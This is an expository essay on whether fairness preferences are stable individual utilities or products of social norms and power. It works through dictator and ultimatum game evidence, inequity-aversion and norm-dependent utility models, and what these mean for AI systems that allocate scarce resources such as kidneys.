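# Fairness preferences as fixed individual utility or as products of social norms and power

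## What the question is and the terms it needs

Fairness preferences are people's rankings of ways to divide something, such as money, work or a scarce medical treatment, among themselves and others. Economists usually infer them from small choices. For example, an experimenter gives a person $10 and tells her she may pass any part of it to a stranger in another room. She passes $2 and keeps $8.

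Two modellers explain that choice differently. The first says she has a taste for equality. She likes money but dislikes being far ahead of someone else, and the two motives balance at $2. The second says she did what the situation called for. Someone in authority handed her money she had not earned and asked whether she would like to share it, and a person who keeps everything in those circumstances looks greedy, perhaps even to herself. Both explanations fit the $2 exactly. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued for decades over which kind of explanation is better, and whether a preference for fairness is part of the individual or a product of the norms, institutions and positions of power around her.

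The answer matters in practice for an allocation system, which is software that decides or recommends how to divide a limited resource among people. A developer might train such a system on thousands of choices like the $2 gift and then ask it to divide something else, such as hours of home care or donor kidneys. If the first modeller is right, the choices show how much weight the person puts on equality, and the system can apply that weight to the new problem with some adjustment for the stakes. If the second modeller is right, the choices are evidence about one kind of situation, and the developer can learn very little from them about kidneys until someone finds out what people regard as appropriate there. In that case, a data set that stores only the amounts also lacks the variable that mattered, which is what the person took the situation to be, and collecting more amounts will not supply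 it.

### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

The $10 choice is a dictator game. The experimenter pairs two people at random, and neither learns who the other is. One of them, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to the other, the recipient, who must accept whatever she is sent. A dictator who cares only about her own money sends nothing.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran the first dictator game in economics in 1986. They gave students a hypothetical choice between splitting $20 evenly with another student and keeping $18 of it, and three-quarters chose the even split. Forsythe and colleagues later used real money and a finer range of amounts, and the mean gift was about a fifth of the sum. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, recounts both experiments and reports that in later replications usually more than 60 per cent of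 dictators give something, with a mean gift of roughly 20 per cent of the endowment. According to Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, average gifts range from 10 to 25 per cent, but the most common choices are to give nothing and to give half, so a gift near the average is not especially typical.

The ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze reported in 1982, has one more move. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum, and the responder either accepts, in which case the sum is divided as proposed, or rejects, in which case both receive nothing. We can predict what purely selfish players would do by working backwards from the responder's choice. She chooses between the offer and nothing, so she accepts any positive amount. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest positive amount he can. In Henrich's (2000) example, with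 $20 to divide in one-dollar units, he offers $1 and keeps $19.

Real players behave differently. Fehr and Schmidt report that the vast majority of offers are between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and that responders reject offers below 20 per cent with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40 per cent and a rejection rate of 16 per cent. Both figures were lower when the sum was larger.

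But a generous ultimatum offer is weak evidence that the proposer is generous. With $10 on the table, a proposer who offers $1 and faces those rejection odds can expect to earn between $3.60 and $5.40, while an even split that the responder is sure to accept earns $5. So a selfish proposer who expects low offers to fail may still offer a lot. Dictators, whose recipients can't reject the split, give less than proposers offer, and Fehr and Schmidt conclude that fear of rejection explains part of the proposers' generosity. It can't explain all of it, since many dictators still give something.

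The rejections are harder to explain by self-interest. A responder who turns down $1 of $10 gives up a dollar to leave the proposer with nothing, and in a single game between strangers she can't earn it back later. Responders who do this generally say that the offer was unfair. The two modellers will disagree about her motive, as they did about the dictator's. One could say that she dislikes being $8 behind, and the other that she is refusing to go along with a breach of the rules and would have accepted the same $1 if a coin toss had produced it.

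### Preferences and utility functions

None of this is a defeat for utility theory as such. A preference is a person's ranking of options, which a researcher infers from choices or from answers to questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation: it belongs to some agent, and it sets one option against another. A utility function represents the ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options:

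A is preferred to B if and only if u(A) > u(B).

The dictator who passed $2 chose the division 8/2 when she could have had 10/0 or 5/5. If she ranks 10/0 second and 5/5 third, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 300, 20 and 1, because only the order counts. To say how much more she prefers one division to another, a researcher needs further measurements, usually choices between lotteries. The numbers don't measure pleasure, although economists once used "utility" in that sense.

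Such numbers exist only if the ranking is transitive and complete. It is transitive if someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. It is complete if she can compare any two options. Completeness is a stronger assumption about lives than about dollars. A person may be unable to say whether she would prefer the death of one particular friend or of two particular acquaintances, and a survey that forces her to answer will record a ranking that she may not have.

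The axioms put no restriction on what the person cares about. List points out that the results of strategic games such as the ultimatum game are evidence against the joint hypothesis that players are in equilibrium (each doing the best they can given what the others do) and that they care only about their own money. An economist can keep the first part and replace the second with a social preference, meaning one that depends on what others receive or intend as well as on one's own payoff. One such preference is inequity aversion, where a person loses utility when payoffs are unequal, whether she is behind or ahead. Another is reciprocity, where a person answers kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility. Reciprocity would explain a rejected ultimatum offer but hardly a gift in the dictator game, since the recipient has done nothing to reciprocate.

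The second modeller can also use a utility function, one that includes both the money and how well the action fits a social norm (norm-dependent utility). Both modellers can therefore agree that a utility function can represent the choice. They disagree about what it should include and how far it remains the same when the situation changes.

### Social norms

A social norm is a shared understanding in a group of which actions are appropriate in a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* similarly defines norms in terms of a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Injunctive norms concern what people think one ought to do, and descriptive norms concern what people see others do. The two can differ. In a group where nearly every dictator passes $2, the descriptive norm is $2, but the same people may all think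 one ought to split the money evenly.

Norms affect behaviour through beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think one ought to. This dependence on others separates a norm from a common habit such as brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people would continue even if they heard that their neighbours had stopped.

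One also cannot infer a norm directly from what people do. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving Ik hunters went out alone so that no one could oblige them to share the catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no sharing norm, even though that norm was why they hunted alone.

On Bicchieri's account, the second modeller is claiming that the $2 depended on the dictator's beliefs about what others do and approve of in her position. If those beliefs had been different, she would have passed a different amount of the same $10.

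### Four things that "fixed" can mean

People who say that fairness preferences are fixed, and people who deny it, often have different things in mind. At least four claims go under the word:

1. The preference is stable over time.
2. The preference does not change with the context when the payoffs stay the same.
3. The person formed the preference independently of society.
4. The preference is entitled to count as it stands when someone decides how to divide things.

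The best-known defence of fixed preferences is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and liken them to the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. They grant that nobody can prove this directly. They think economists should adopt it if it gets better results, because it leads them to look for changes in prices and incomes instead of stopping at "tastes differ".

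A change in behaviour does not by itself refute the assumption that tastes are stable, which makes the assumption harder to test than it looks. Someone who hears a lot of good music comes to want more of it. On Stigler and Becker's account, she has become a more skilled listener and gets more appreciation from an hour of listening, while her taste has stayed the same. One could explain a dictator whose gifts grow over the years in a similar way. A modeller of fairness does not need Stigler and Becker's further thesis that tastes are alike in everyone. Fehr and Schmidt stress that many subjects behave quite selfishly while many others do not.

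The second claim can fail where the first holds. A woman who gives strangers $2 of every $10 windfall but none of her wages, and who will do the same in ten years, has a stable pattern of giving that depends on context. A defender of the second claim might reply that an earned dollar and a found dollar are different outcomes, so the payoffs differ. But if every difference in context counts as a difference in payoff, the second claim can't be false and is no longer informative to a modeller. On a more radical view, mentioned in the entry on preferences, people construct their overall preferences when a researcher elicits them through a choice, a survey or a game, so the procedure helps create the preferences it measures.

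As for the third claim, the sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb the norms of their society from infancy onwards until conformity is a lasting part of their character. A boy might grow up in a family where whoever cuts the cake takes the smallest slice, and still do so at seventy with his grandchildren, with strangers, and in company that finds it odd. The first claim would be true of him and the second would seem to be, but the third would be false because he learned the rule from his family. His case shows that a preference can be socially learned and last for life, even if Parsons's general theory is wrong. One objection to that theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people pick up new norms relatively easily when they marry or move from student to faculty. A preference can also be temporary without being socially learned. Hungry people prefer food to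 rest without society teaching them to, and that preference comes and goes within hours.

The first three claims describe people, while the fourth concerns how others ought to treat a person's ranking. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, observes that economists need tastes for two purposes. Together with expectations, tastes determine what people choose, and in welfare economics they also set the standard for which arrangements are morally permissible. A preference can be useful for predicting choices but a bad moral standard. If a hospital clerk always ranks men above women for transplants, a model that includes his ranking will predict his choices very well, but it doesn't follow that a kidney programme should give the ranking any weight.

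Stigler and Becker describe a traditional view that people can be criticised for satisfying their desires inefficiently, but that the desires themselves must be taken as given. This rule is at least workable for explaining behaviour, but using it to decide who gets a kidney means taking a moral position. Philosophers mostly avoid the unrestricted form of that position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people think satisfying any preference whatever contributes to well-being, though a number of philosophers defend refined versions of the view. Conversely, a judgement that someone reached last week, after long conversations with patients, may deserve full weight even though it is neither old nor independent of society. A developer who finds that people give the same answers in March and September has evidence that their preferences are stable, but not yet that those preferences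 are independent of society or deserve moral weight.

### Norms and power

The statement "Society shapes what people call fair" also combines two claims. One is that a person's ranking reflects a shared understanding in her group. The other is that it reflects someone's ability to determine her options or penalize dissent.

Norms can arise without anyone in charge. The entry on social norms compares them to a grammar, a system of rules about what is acceptable that nobody designed. Queuing at a bus stop is one such norm, and it need not favour anyone in particular. Power can affect what people call fair even where they have no shared understanding of fairness. For example, a tenant farmer might tell a surveyor that half the crop is a fair rent because the landlord's agent is listening, in which case she is misreporting her ranking. Or she might say so because she has stopped imagining anything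 better, in which case the ranking itself has adapted to her options (an adaptive preference). In either case, the tenants may never have agreed on what rent is proper.

A norm often reflects both efficiency and power, and the practice alone won't show how much of each. The economist George Akerlof explained sharecropping, in which the tenant keeps a share of the harvest, as an efficient norm. A share gives the tenant a reason to do more than the minimum, which a fixed wage does not. This would explain why the tenant carries the risk of a failed crop, even though the landlord is much richer and one would expect him to carry it. Another possible explanation is that the landlord had the power to insist on these terms. The size of the share fits both explanations, and so does the tenant's sincere statement that it is fair. If the second explanation is true, a system that learns from her statement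 will offer the landlord's terms to the next tenant as the community's idea of fairness.

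## Two families of formal model: preferences over outcomes and norm-dependent utility

To predict the dictator's next choice, a modeller has to specify what the dictator cares about and how much. Most of the utility functions economists have proposed for this belong to one of two families. In the first, a person cares about the amounts that she and other people end up with. In the second, she cares about her own amount and about how appropriate her action is. For a single $10 gift, the two can be the same function with different labels, but they make different predictions when something other than the money changes.

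### Preferences over outcomes

Fehr and Schmidt published the best-known function of the first family in 1999. For two people it is

U = own payoff − α × (shortfall, if she is behind) − β × (lead, if she is ahead).

The weight α measures how much she dislikes being behind, and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. They also keep β below 1, so nobody would throw away a dollar just to shorten her lead. In a larger group, she compares herself with each of the others separately and averages the results.

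Bicchieri (2005) applies this function to the ultimatum game in *A taste for fairness*. If the players are dividing $10 and the responder's α is 1, an offer of $3 would leave her $4 behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her. Rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects. An offer of $4 would leave her only $2 behind and is worth 2, so she accepts. She breaks even at $3.33, where the offer equals the shortfall. For other values of α, the threshold is 10α/(1 + 2α). A responder with α = 0 accepts any positive offer. As α grows, the threshold approaches $5 but never reaches it, so no responder in this model rejects an equal split.

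Each dollar that the proposer passes costs her $1 and shortens her lead by $2, which is worth 2β to her. If β is above 1/2, she gains by passing more until the split is even, so she offers any responder $5. If β is below 1/2, she would rather pass nothing and makes an offer only because the responder might reject. If she also knows that the responder's α is 1, she offers a little over $3.33. Usually she doesn't know α and has to weigh the savings from a lower offer against the higher chance of rejection.

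The same arithmetic fits behavior poorly in the dictator game, where no one can reject. A dictator with β above 1/2 gives half, and one with β below 1/2 gives nothing. The model fits the woman who passed $2 only if her β is exactly 1/2, and then she is indifferent among all gifts from nothing to $5. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this drawback and note that a curved function avoids it but is less tractable. For instance, if being ahead lowers her utility by 1/24 of the square of her lead, the division 8/2 is worth 8 − 36/24 = 6.50 to her, 10/0 is worth 5.83 and 5/5 is worth 5, which matches her ranking of the three.

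A model with fixed weights can accommodate large changes in behaviour, as long as the rules have changed what each person can do about the payoffs. Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of α and β across people that fits ultimatum results, kept it unchanged, and report that it predicts behaviour surprisingly well in many bargaining, market and cooperation games. If several proposers compete for one responder, even very inequity-averse players end up with lopsided divisions, because none of them can make the division more equal alone. When players can punish those who contribute nothing to a common fund, a few inequity-averse people may be enough to make selfish people contribute.

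Bolton and Ockenfels proposed a similar function in 2000, in which a person cares about her own payoff and her share of the total and, for a given payoff, prefers an equal share. With two players it usually gives much the same results as Fehr and Schmidt's function, but with three the results may differ. Suppose one person has $5 while the others have $9 and $1. She holds exactly a third of the $15, so the inequality between the others does not lower her utility on Bolton and Ockenfels's function. On Fehr and Schmidt's, with α = 1 and β = 1/2, she loses $2 of utility from being behind one person and $1 from being ahead of the other.

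A more general function comes from Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. In their model a person's utility is a weighted average of two payoffs:

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × the other person's payoff.

The weight w is ρ when she is ahead and σ when she is behind, and it falls by θ if the other person has misbehaved. Fehr and Schmidt's two-person function is the special case where ρ = β, σ = −α and θ = 0. Charness and Rabin think σ is more often slightly positive, which matters when helping someone increases inequality. Offered a choice between $4 each and a division that gives her $3.80 and the other person $8, an inequity-averse person takes the equal split. Someone with σ = 0.1 values the unequal division at 0.9 × 3.80 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.22, so she gives up 20 cents to give the other person $4 more.

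With σ = 0.1 and no misbehaviour, she would also accept $1 out of $10, which is worth 1.80 to her. If she thinks the proposer has misbehaved and θ is 0.3, her weight on his payoff drops to −0.2. The offer is then worth 1.2 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.60, and she rejects it. A model of individual preferences can therefore explain a responder who rejects $1 from a person but would accept it from a coin toss.

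In Rabin's 1993 reciprocity model, utility depends on beliefs about intentions. As Bicchieri presents it, a person's utility is her own payoff, plus the kindness she expects from the other, plus the product of that kindness and her own. A person's kindness is the other's payoff minus a fair payoff, divided by the range of payoffs she could have given. Someone who could have passed anything from $0 to $10 and passes $2 falls $3 short of the midpoint, which Rabin treats as fair, so her kindness is −0.3. A person who expects to be treated like that gains from being unkind in return, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Bicchieri objects that the model doesn't restrict what people believe about each other. Many outcomes can therefore be equilibria, and the modeller can't say which to expect.

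Both reciprocity models need a standard of fair treatment to count an act as unkind. Rabin sets it at a midpoint, while Charness and Rabin leave misbehaviour largely unspecified in the simple version of their model. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, argue that every model of fairness presupposes agreement about which distributions are fair, and therefore already contains a norm. Fehr and Schmidt's equal split is also such a standard. They justify it on the grounds that subjects usually enter an experiment as equals, but this justification is much weaker for a landlord and a tenant.

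### Putting the norm into the function

In the second family, the norm has a term of its own. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, write the utility of an action a as

u(a) = V(payoff from a) + γN(a).

V is the value of the money. N(a) is the group's shared judgement of how appropriate the action is, from −1 for very inappropriate to 1 for very appropriate. The weight γ is the person's norm sensitivity, and someone with γ = 0 takes the most money. Because N is a rating of actions rather than payoffs, two actions with the same payoffs can have different ratings. N also covers every available action, including those that fall short of the ideal. For example, being on time is best at both a funeral and a bar with friends, but being five minutes late is worse at the funeral.

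An example with invented ratings shows how this works. A woman divides $10 and can pass $0, $2 or $5. Her γ is 3, and V is the number of dollars. In one situation the experimenter gives her the money, and in the other she has earned it.

| She passes | She keeps | N, money handed to her | Utility | N, money earned | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | −0.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 10.6 |
| $2 | $8 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
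| $5 | $5 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 7.7 |

She passes $2 when the money was handed to her and nothing when she earned it. Her γ and the payoffs are the same in both cases. The even split remains the most appropriate action, as Krupka and Weber found in all the dictator games they examined. The norms differ only in how bad it looks to choose a different split. A person with γ = 10 would pass $5 in both situations and a person with γ = 0 would pass nothing in either, so the change in norms affects only people in between.

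No pair of values for α and β can produce this switch. Each of the three divisions gives each person the same amount in both situations, so Fehr and Schmidt's function ranks the divisions the same way in both, and so would a curved version of it. A defender could say that earning the money changes what counts as an equal outcome, and measure inequality from a different benchmark. But she would then need to know which benchmark people consider right when money is earned, which is the information N contains.

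Kimbrough and Vostroknutov use a slightly different function. For a dictator who divides a pie of 2 and keeps x, where the norm is to give half, it is

U = x − φg(|x − 1|).

Here φ is her norm sensitivity, and g is a penalty that rises at an increasing rate as she departs from the even split. If g is the square of that departure, she keeps 1 + 1/(2φ), up to the whole pie. She keeps everything if φ is 1/2 or less, 1.5 if φ is 1, and 1.1 if φ is 5. The dictator who kept $8 of $10 kept 1.6 on this scale, so her φ is about 0.83.

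That function is equivalent to the curved version of inequity aversion. A dictator who keeps more than half has a lead of twice her departure from the even split, so the squared lead is four times the squared departure. A φ of 0.83 and a penalty of 1/24 of the squared lead therefore describe the same preferences over the $10. With data only on gifts in this game, researchers cannot use any statistical method to tell whether the dictator dislikes being ahead or dislikes breaking a norm of equal division.

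The two interpretations make different predictions if the norm is to keep everything, as it might be when the dictator has earned the right to divide the pie. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov point out that people with high and low φ will then all keep the whole pie. Someone very sensitive to norms is generous only where the norm requires it, and elsewhere may look just like a selfish person.

In the norm-dependent model of the ultimatum game, if the norm is to reject anything less than half, accepting a low offer lowers a responder's utility by φ, her sensitivity to the norm. She accepts 0.6 out of 2 if her φ is below 0.6, and rejects it if her φ is higher. So people with greater norm sensitivity should reject more offers, even if they don't mind getting less than the proposer. The model's prediction for proposers is less clear, since a proposer who doesn't care about the norm will still offer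 a lot if she expects the responder to enforce it.

### Conditional preferences

Krupka and Weber treat N as given, while Bicchieri asks when a norm affects someone. Her answer depends on the two expectations from the first section, that others follow the norm and that others expect them to follow it too. She defines a norm as existing if enough people know the rule and where it applies, and would prefer to follow it when they hold both expectations, so a norm can exist even where nobody follows it.

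Her utility function subtracts from a person's own payoff a constant k times the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes anyone. In the ultimatum game, if the norm prescribes an offer of n dollars, a responder who accepts a smaller offer x gets

U = x − k(n − x).

With n = $5 and k = 2, the responder accepts offers of at least $3.33, as does the inequity-averse responder with α = 1. Bicchieri notes that the two models also match for the proposer when k = 2β. But if both players see themselves as buyer and seller and expect the seller to take the larger share, n might be $3. The same responder, with k unchanged, would then accept offers as low as $2.

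Bicchieri also derives a prediction for a dictator who must choose between keeping $6 while the recipient gets $1 and an even split of $5 each. An inequity-averse dictator with β above 0.2 takes the even split. If the experimenter then tells her that the recipient doesn't know about the game and never will, the payoffs don't change, so the inequity-aversion model predicts the same choice. On Bicchieri's theory, her preference depended partly on believing that the recipient expected something of her, and a recipient who doesn't know about the game can't expect anything. Bicchieri therefore predicts that most dictators would keep the $6.

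### Norms without a taste for fairness

Ken Binmore, a game theorist, thinks economists can explain most of this behaviour with little or no fairness in the utility function. His theory depends on the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only her own plan. In *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), Binmore argues that everyday life consists largely of repeated interactions with many equilibria. People have to settle who goes through a door first, how long each person speaks, and who takes how much of a popular dish. Fairness norms settle such questions by picking out one equilibrium that everyone can expect the others to follow.

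Sharing can be an equilibrium among selfish individuals if they meet again. Vampire bats die if they fail to find blood for several nights in a row, and a bat that has fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, even an unrelated one. It is much more likely to do so for a bat that has helped it before, so a bat that refuses to share is less likely to be fed later. According to Binmore, human foragers share food mostly because the others will punish them if they don't. On this view fairness balances power but does not replace it, because a norm that gave a strong party less than it could get by ignoring the norm wouldn't last.

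The ultimatum game has many equilibria even when people play it once and care only about money. Suppose the responder plans to accept $4 or more and reject anything less, and the proposer plans to offer $4. Neither can earn more by changing only their own plan. The same holds if both plans use another amount. Working backwards, as in the first section, rules these equilibria out, because a responder who faced an offer of $3 would earn more by accepting it. But while proposers keep offering $4, she never faces that offer, so she has no occasion to learn this.

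*A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) uses a simulation to show how slow such learning can be. Simulated players began with a norm under which the proposer offered about $33 of $40. They took some 5,000 rounds to move significantly away from it, and eventually settled on an offer of about $10. Laboratory subjects typically play about ten rounds. Binmore and Swierzbinski therefore think that inexperienced subjects follow whichever norm the experiment brings to mind, rather than maximising a utility function, selfish or otherwise, and that they have little chance to unlearn that norm in the ultimatum game.

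Multiple equilibria do not explain giving in the dictator game, because a dictator who cares only about money does best by keeping everything, whatever anyone else plans. To explain her $2, Binmore has to rely entirely on the other part of his account, that she has carried over a habit from everyday life, where people meet again. This implies that she would give less as she gained experience, whereas on Krupka and Weber's model she would keep giving as long as N stayed the same.

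Herbert Gintis objects in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* that the repeated-game equilibria Binmore uses are not dynamically stable when several people are involved, so a group disturbed from one might not return to it. He also thinks that humans evolved to care about reciprocity for its own sake. Lahno (2016) surveys theories of this kind in *Norms as Equilibria* and doubts that a pure rational-choice account can fully explain why norms motivate people. An equilibrium gives each person a self-interested reason to conform while the others do, but it doesn't obviously explain why someone feels that she ought to conform, or why she is angry at a stranger who didn't. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, keep Binmore's idea that norms are context-dependent solutions to strategic problems but make conditional preferences part of the solution.

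### Whether the preferences themselves change

Every function so far has a weight (α, β, γ, φ or k) that the modeller takes as given. Stigler and Becker would approve. Their method for keeping tastes constant is to separate what people buy from what they ultimately want. For the music listener of the first section, whose skill grows as she listens, they write

utility = U(M, Z), where M = M(time spent listening, skill).

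M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she wants. With greater skill, each unit of appreciation takes fewer resources, so she consumes more of it while the function U stays the same. With heroin, by contrast, past use reduces her capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin. If she is unwilling to go without euphoria, her heroin use rises while her euphoria falls. Stigler and Becker derive testable predictions from this, for example that a tax should reduce the use of a harmfully addictive good relatively little and the use of a beneficially addictive one a good deal.

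The method extends easily to norms. If people want approval, as they want music appreciation, then a norm in effect sets the price of each action in lost approval. A dictator who keeps the last $2 loses a lot of approval where others strongly disapprove of keeping everything, and little where they don't mind. On this reading, N contains the prices and γ is the unchanging taste, so someone who accepts Stigler and Becker's view of tastes can accept Krupka and Weber's function without contradiction.

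Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argues that markets and other economic institutions can also change people's preferences, which he defines broadly as "reasons for behavior", including habits, values and the way a person construes a situation. Institutions can affect preferences in five ways: through how people frame a choice, whether outside rewards displace their own motives, which norms survive, what tasks they do all day, and how they learn values from others. In one experiment he describes, Breer and Locke changed people's attitudes on apparently unrelated matters within four hours by giving them different sets of tasks. A worker who becomes a foreman may likewise take on a foreman's opinions, because it is uncomfortable to give orders while believing that one shouldn't.

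Bowles distinguishes a changed preference from a changed incentive. A warehouse worker whose firm starts paying bonuses by rank may stop helping her colleagues. If she helps them again as soon as the bonuses end, only her incentives had changed. If she is also less generous to strangers, where the bonuses don't apply, Bowles would call her preference endogenous. In terms of Krupka and Weber's function, one would still have to find out whether her γ had fallen or her idea of what other people think appropriate had changed. Bowles admits that little of the evidence for his five effects would convince a confirmed sceptic. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, later reported an experiment in which market competition both encouraged opportunism and reduced people's regard for others.

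### What each model holds constant

Norm-dependent utility is still individual utility. Society supplies N, but γ belongs to the person, and she chooses the action that maximizes her own utility. Krupka and Weber estimate that people will give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than inappropriate, and that this amount is fairly constant across experiments. They conclude that people have a generally stable preference for complying with norms. Both families are therefore theories of individuals, and someone who accepts the second can believe in fixed preferences as firmly as Fehr and Schmidt do.

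The two families differ in what a modeller may hold fixed from one situation to the next. Fehr and Schmidt hold fixed α and β, a person's aversion to having less and to having more than others, and recalculate the payoffs. Krupka and Weber hold fixed γ, the weight a person puts on following norms, but have to measure N, the social appropriateness of each action, again in each situation. In Bicchieri's model, a person's sensitivity to a norm, k, stays the same, and the modeller asks what people now expect of each other. Binmore and Swierzbinski assume that players bring the norm itself to the first few rounds, but expect those with enough experience and incentive to end up close to an equilibrium of the game with money payoffs. If Bowles is right, a modeller can hold γ or α fixed only while people live under much the same institutions.

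The two families therefore conflict directly on the second of the four meanings of "fixed". Changing the context while keeping the payoffs the same should not affect a person's choice under Fehr and Schmidt's function, but it can reverse the choice under Krupka and Weber's. Neither function covers how a person acquired her weights or whether those weights ought to count.

### Whether such models can be wrong

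Economists have long been reluctant to explain puzzling behaviour by changing their assumptions about preferences. According to Fehr and Schmidt, the usual objection is that one can explain anything by assuming the right preferences. Binmore similarly notes that any consistent behaviour can be modelled as the maximisation of something. A norm term seems especially open to this objection, because a modeller who may choose N after seeing what people did can rate the chosen action 1 and every other action −1, make γ large enough, and fit any choice.

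Bicchieri applies her model to an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang in which some dictators could avoid learning what the recipient would get. If the norm is the same with and without that option, the most common choices imply a k above 0.25 in one version and below 0.25 in the other, so her model does no better than Fehr and Schmidt's. She avoids the contradiction by arguing that the uncertainty keeps people from applying the norm. That may well be true, but it doesn't help explain the behaviour if the behaviour is the only evidence for it.

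Krupka and Weber measure N separately. They describe a choice to one group of people, who rate each available action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They pay respondents for matching the ratings that others give, so respondents have good reason to report what they think everyone recognises rather than their private opinions. A different group then makes the choice. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measure the other part of the function, a person's norm sensitivity, in a task where following an arbitrary rule costs that person money and doesn't affect anyone else's payment.

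If N is measured in advance, people's choices can contradict the model. In the table, a woman who passes $2 of the money handed to her must have a γ between 2.5 and 3.33, because with a lower value she would have passed nothing and with a higher one $5. Any γ in that range implies that she keeps all the money she has earned. If she passes $5 of her earned money, no value of γ accounts for both choices. Real tests are less clear-cut, because people make mistakes and Krupka and Weber estimate probabilities of choice for a whole group, but the principle is the same. Fehr and Schmidt answer the objection similarly for inequity aversion when they take their weights from the ultimatum game and use them to predict other games. Stigler and Becker's theory is more vulnerable to the objection, because a modeller who can't observe the stock of skill can always suppose that it changed by whatever amount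 would keep tastes constant.

A drawback of measuring norms independently is that someone who knows γ must ask people about a new situation before predicting behaviour in it, whereas someone who knows α and β needs only the payoffs. Krupka and Weber's method provides N only for the actions that the researcher describes, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov say that no theory exists that derives N from the features of a situation. For simplicity, they also assume that everyone perceives a norm and agrees about its content. If half of a population thinks kidneys should go to the youngest patients and the other half thinks they should go to those who have waited longest, the average rating of each rule may be close to zero, as it would be if nobody cared.

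## The argument that rational choice theory leaves out how values are formed

A norm rating such as Krupka and Weber's N measures how appropriate a group considers an action, but not why. Suppose two people rate it very appropriate to give the next donor kidney to the patient who has waited longest. One thinks a queue treats patients as equals, and the other thinks the hospital promised to follow the list and should keep its word. They then learn that richer patients see specialists sooner and so join the list earlier. The first person now has a reason to change her rating, while the second may not, and a modeller with only their ratings could not have predicted the difference.

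Some philosophers, and more recently some AI researchers, think that rational choice theory as a whole has this gap. Their argument has four steps:

1. Rational choice theory requires only that a person's preferences be consistent.
2. Fairness gets its content from shared practices, from people's roles and from the reasons they give one another.
3. A model that records only rankings therefore loses what explains a choice.
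4. It also loses what would justify revising that choice.

An account of rationality that requires only consistency is thin. The opposite term, "thick", comes from moral philosophy, where Bernard Williams used it in 1985 for concepts that both describe and evaluate. Calling a clerk's decision bad expresses only disapproval, while calling it nepotistic also tells us that the clerk favoured a relative. Fairness is a thick value in a similar sense, because we need to know something about a group's practices and reasons to understand what its members mean by a fair share.

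### The last apple

The first step only describes the axioms, and few economists would object to it. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen goes further, arguing that one can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as her objectives, values or norms.

Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who takes nothing if the fruit basket holds one apple, because taking the last one would be rude, but takes an apple if it holds two. Going by her choices alone, she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second, though the only difference is another apple that she leaves in the basket. Unless she is indifferent, no utility function that assigns one number to "an apple" and one to "nothing" can produce both choices. But anyone who knows the rule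 about last apples can see that she is behaving consistently.

Inequity aversion could also explain why a guest would take one of two apples but leave the last one. If she takes the only apple, she has more fruit than anyone else at the table, but if she takes one of two, somebody else can have the same. To rule this out, suppose everyone else is allergic to apples and the host will throw away whatever is left. A guest who still leaves the last apple is doing what she thinks a polite guest does, since taking it wouldn't leave anyone else with less.

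Defenders of the standard theory reply that Sen has described the options badly. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when another is left" are different options, and a person can consistently rank the first below taking nothing and the second above it. This reply is clearly right in some cases. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. He has learned something about the house from the second offer, so tea there is no longer the same outcome.

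But if a modeller may include anything about the menu in the description of an option, no option ever appears on two menus, and no pair of choices can be inconsistent. A guest who takes apples only from baskets with an even number of them would be as rational as the polite guest. The philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rule allows the modeller to include manners and probably excludes whether the number of apples is even. But she now has to decide which differences give people a reason to choose, and the consistency axioms don't specify them.

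*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) formalizes the reply. It represents a norm as a list of prohibited pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that one must not choose from it. The rule about last apples is a single pair, the menu {nothing, apple} and the option "apple". A person's choices are rational, given the norm, if there is some ranking on which she always chooses the best permitted option. The guest passes this test if she ranks an apple above nothing.

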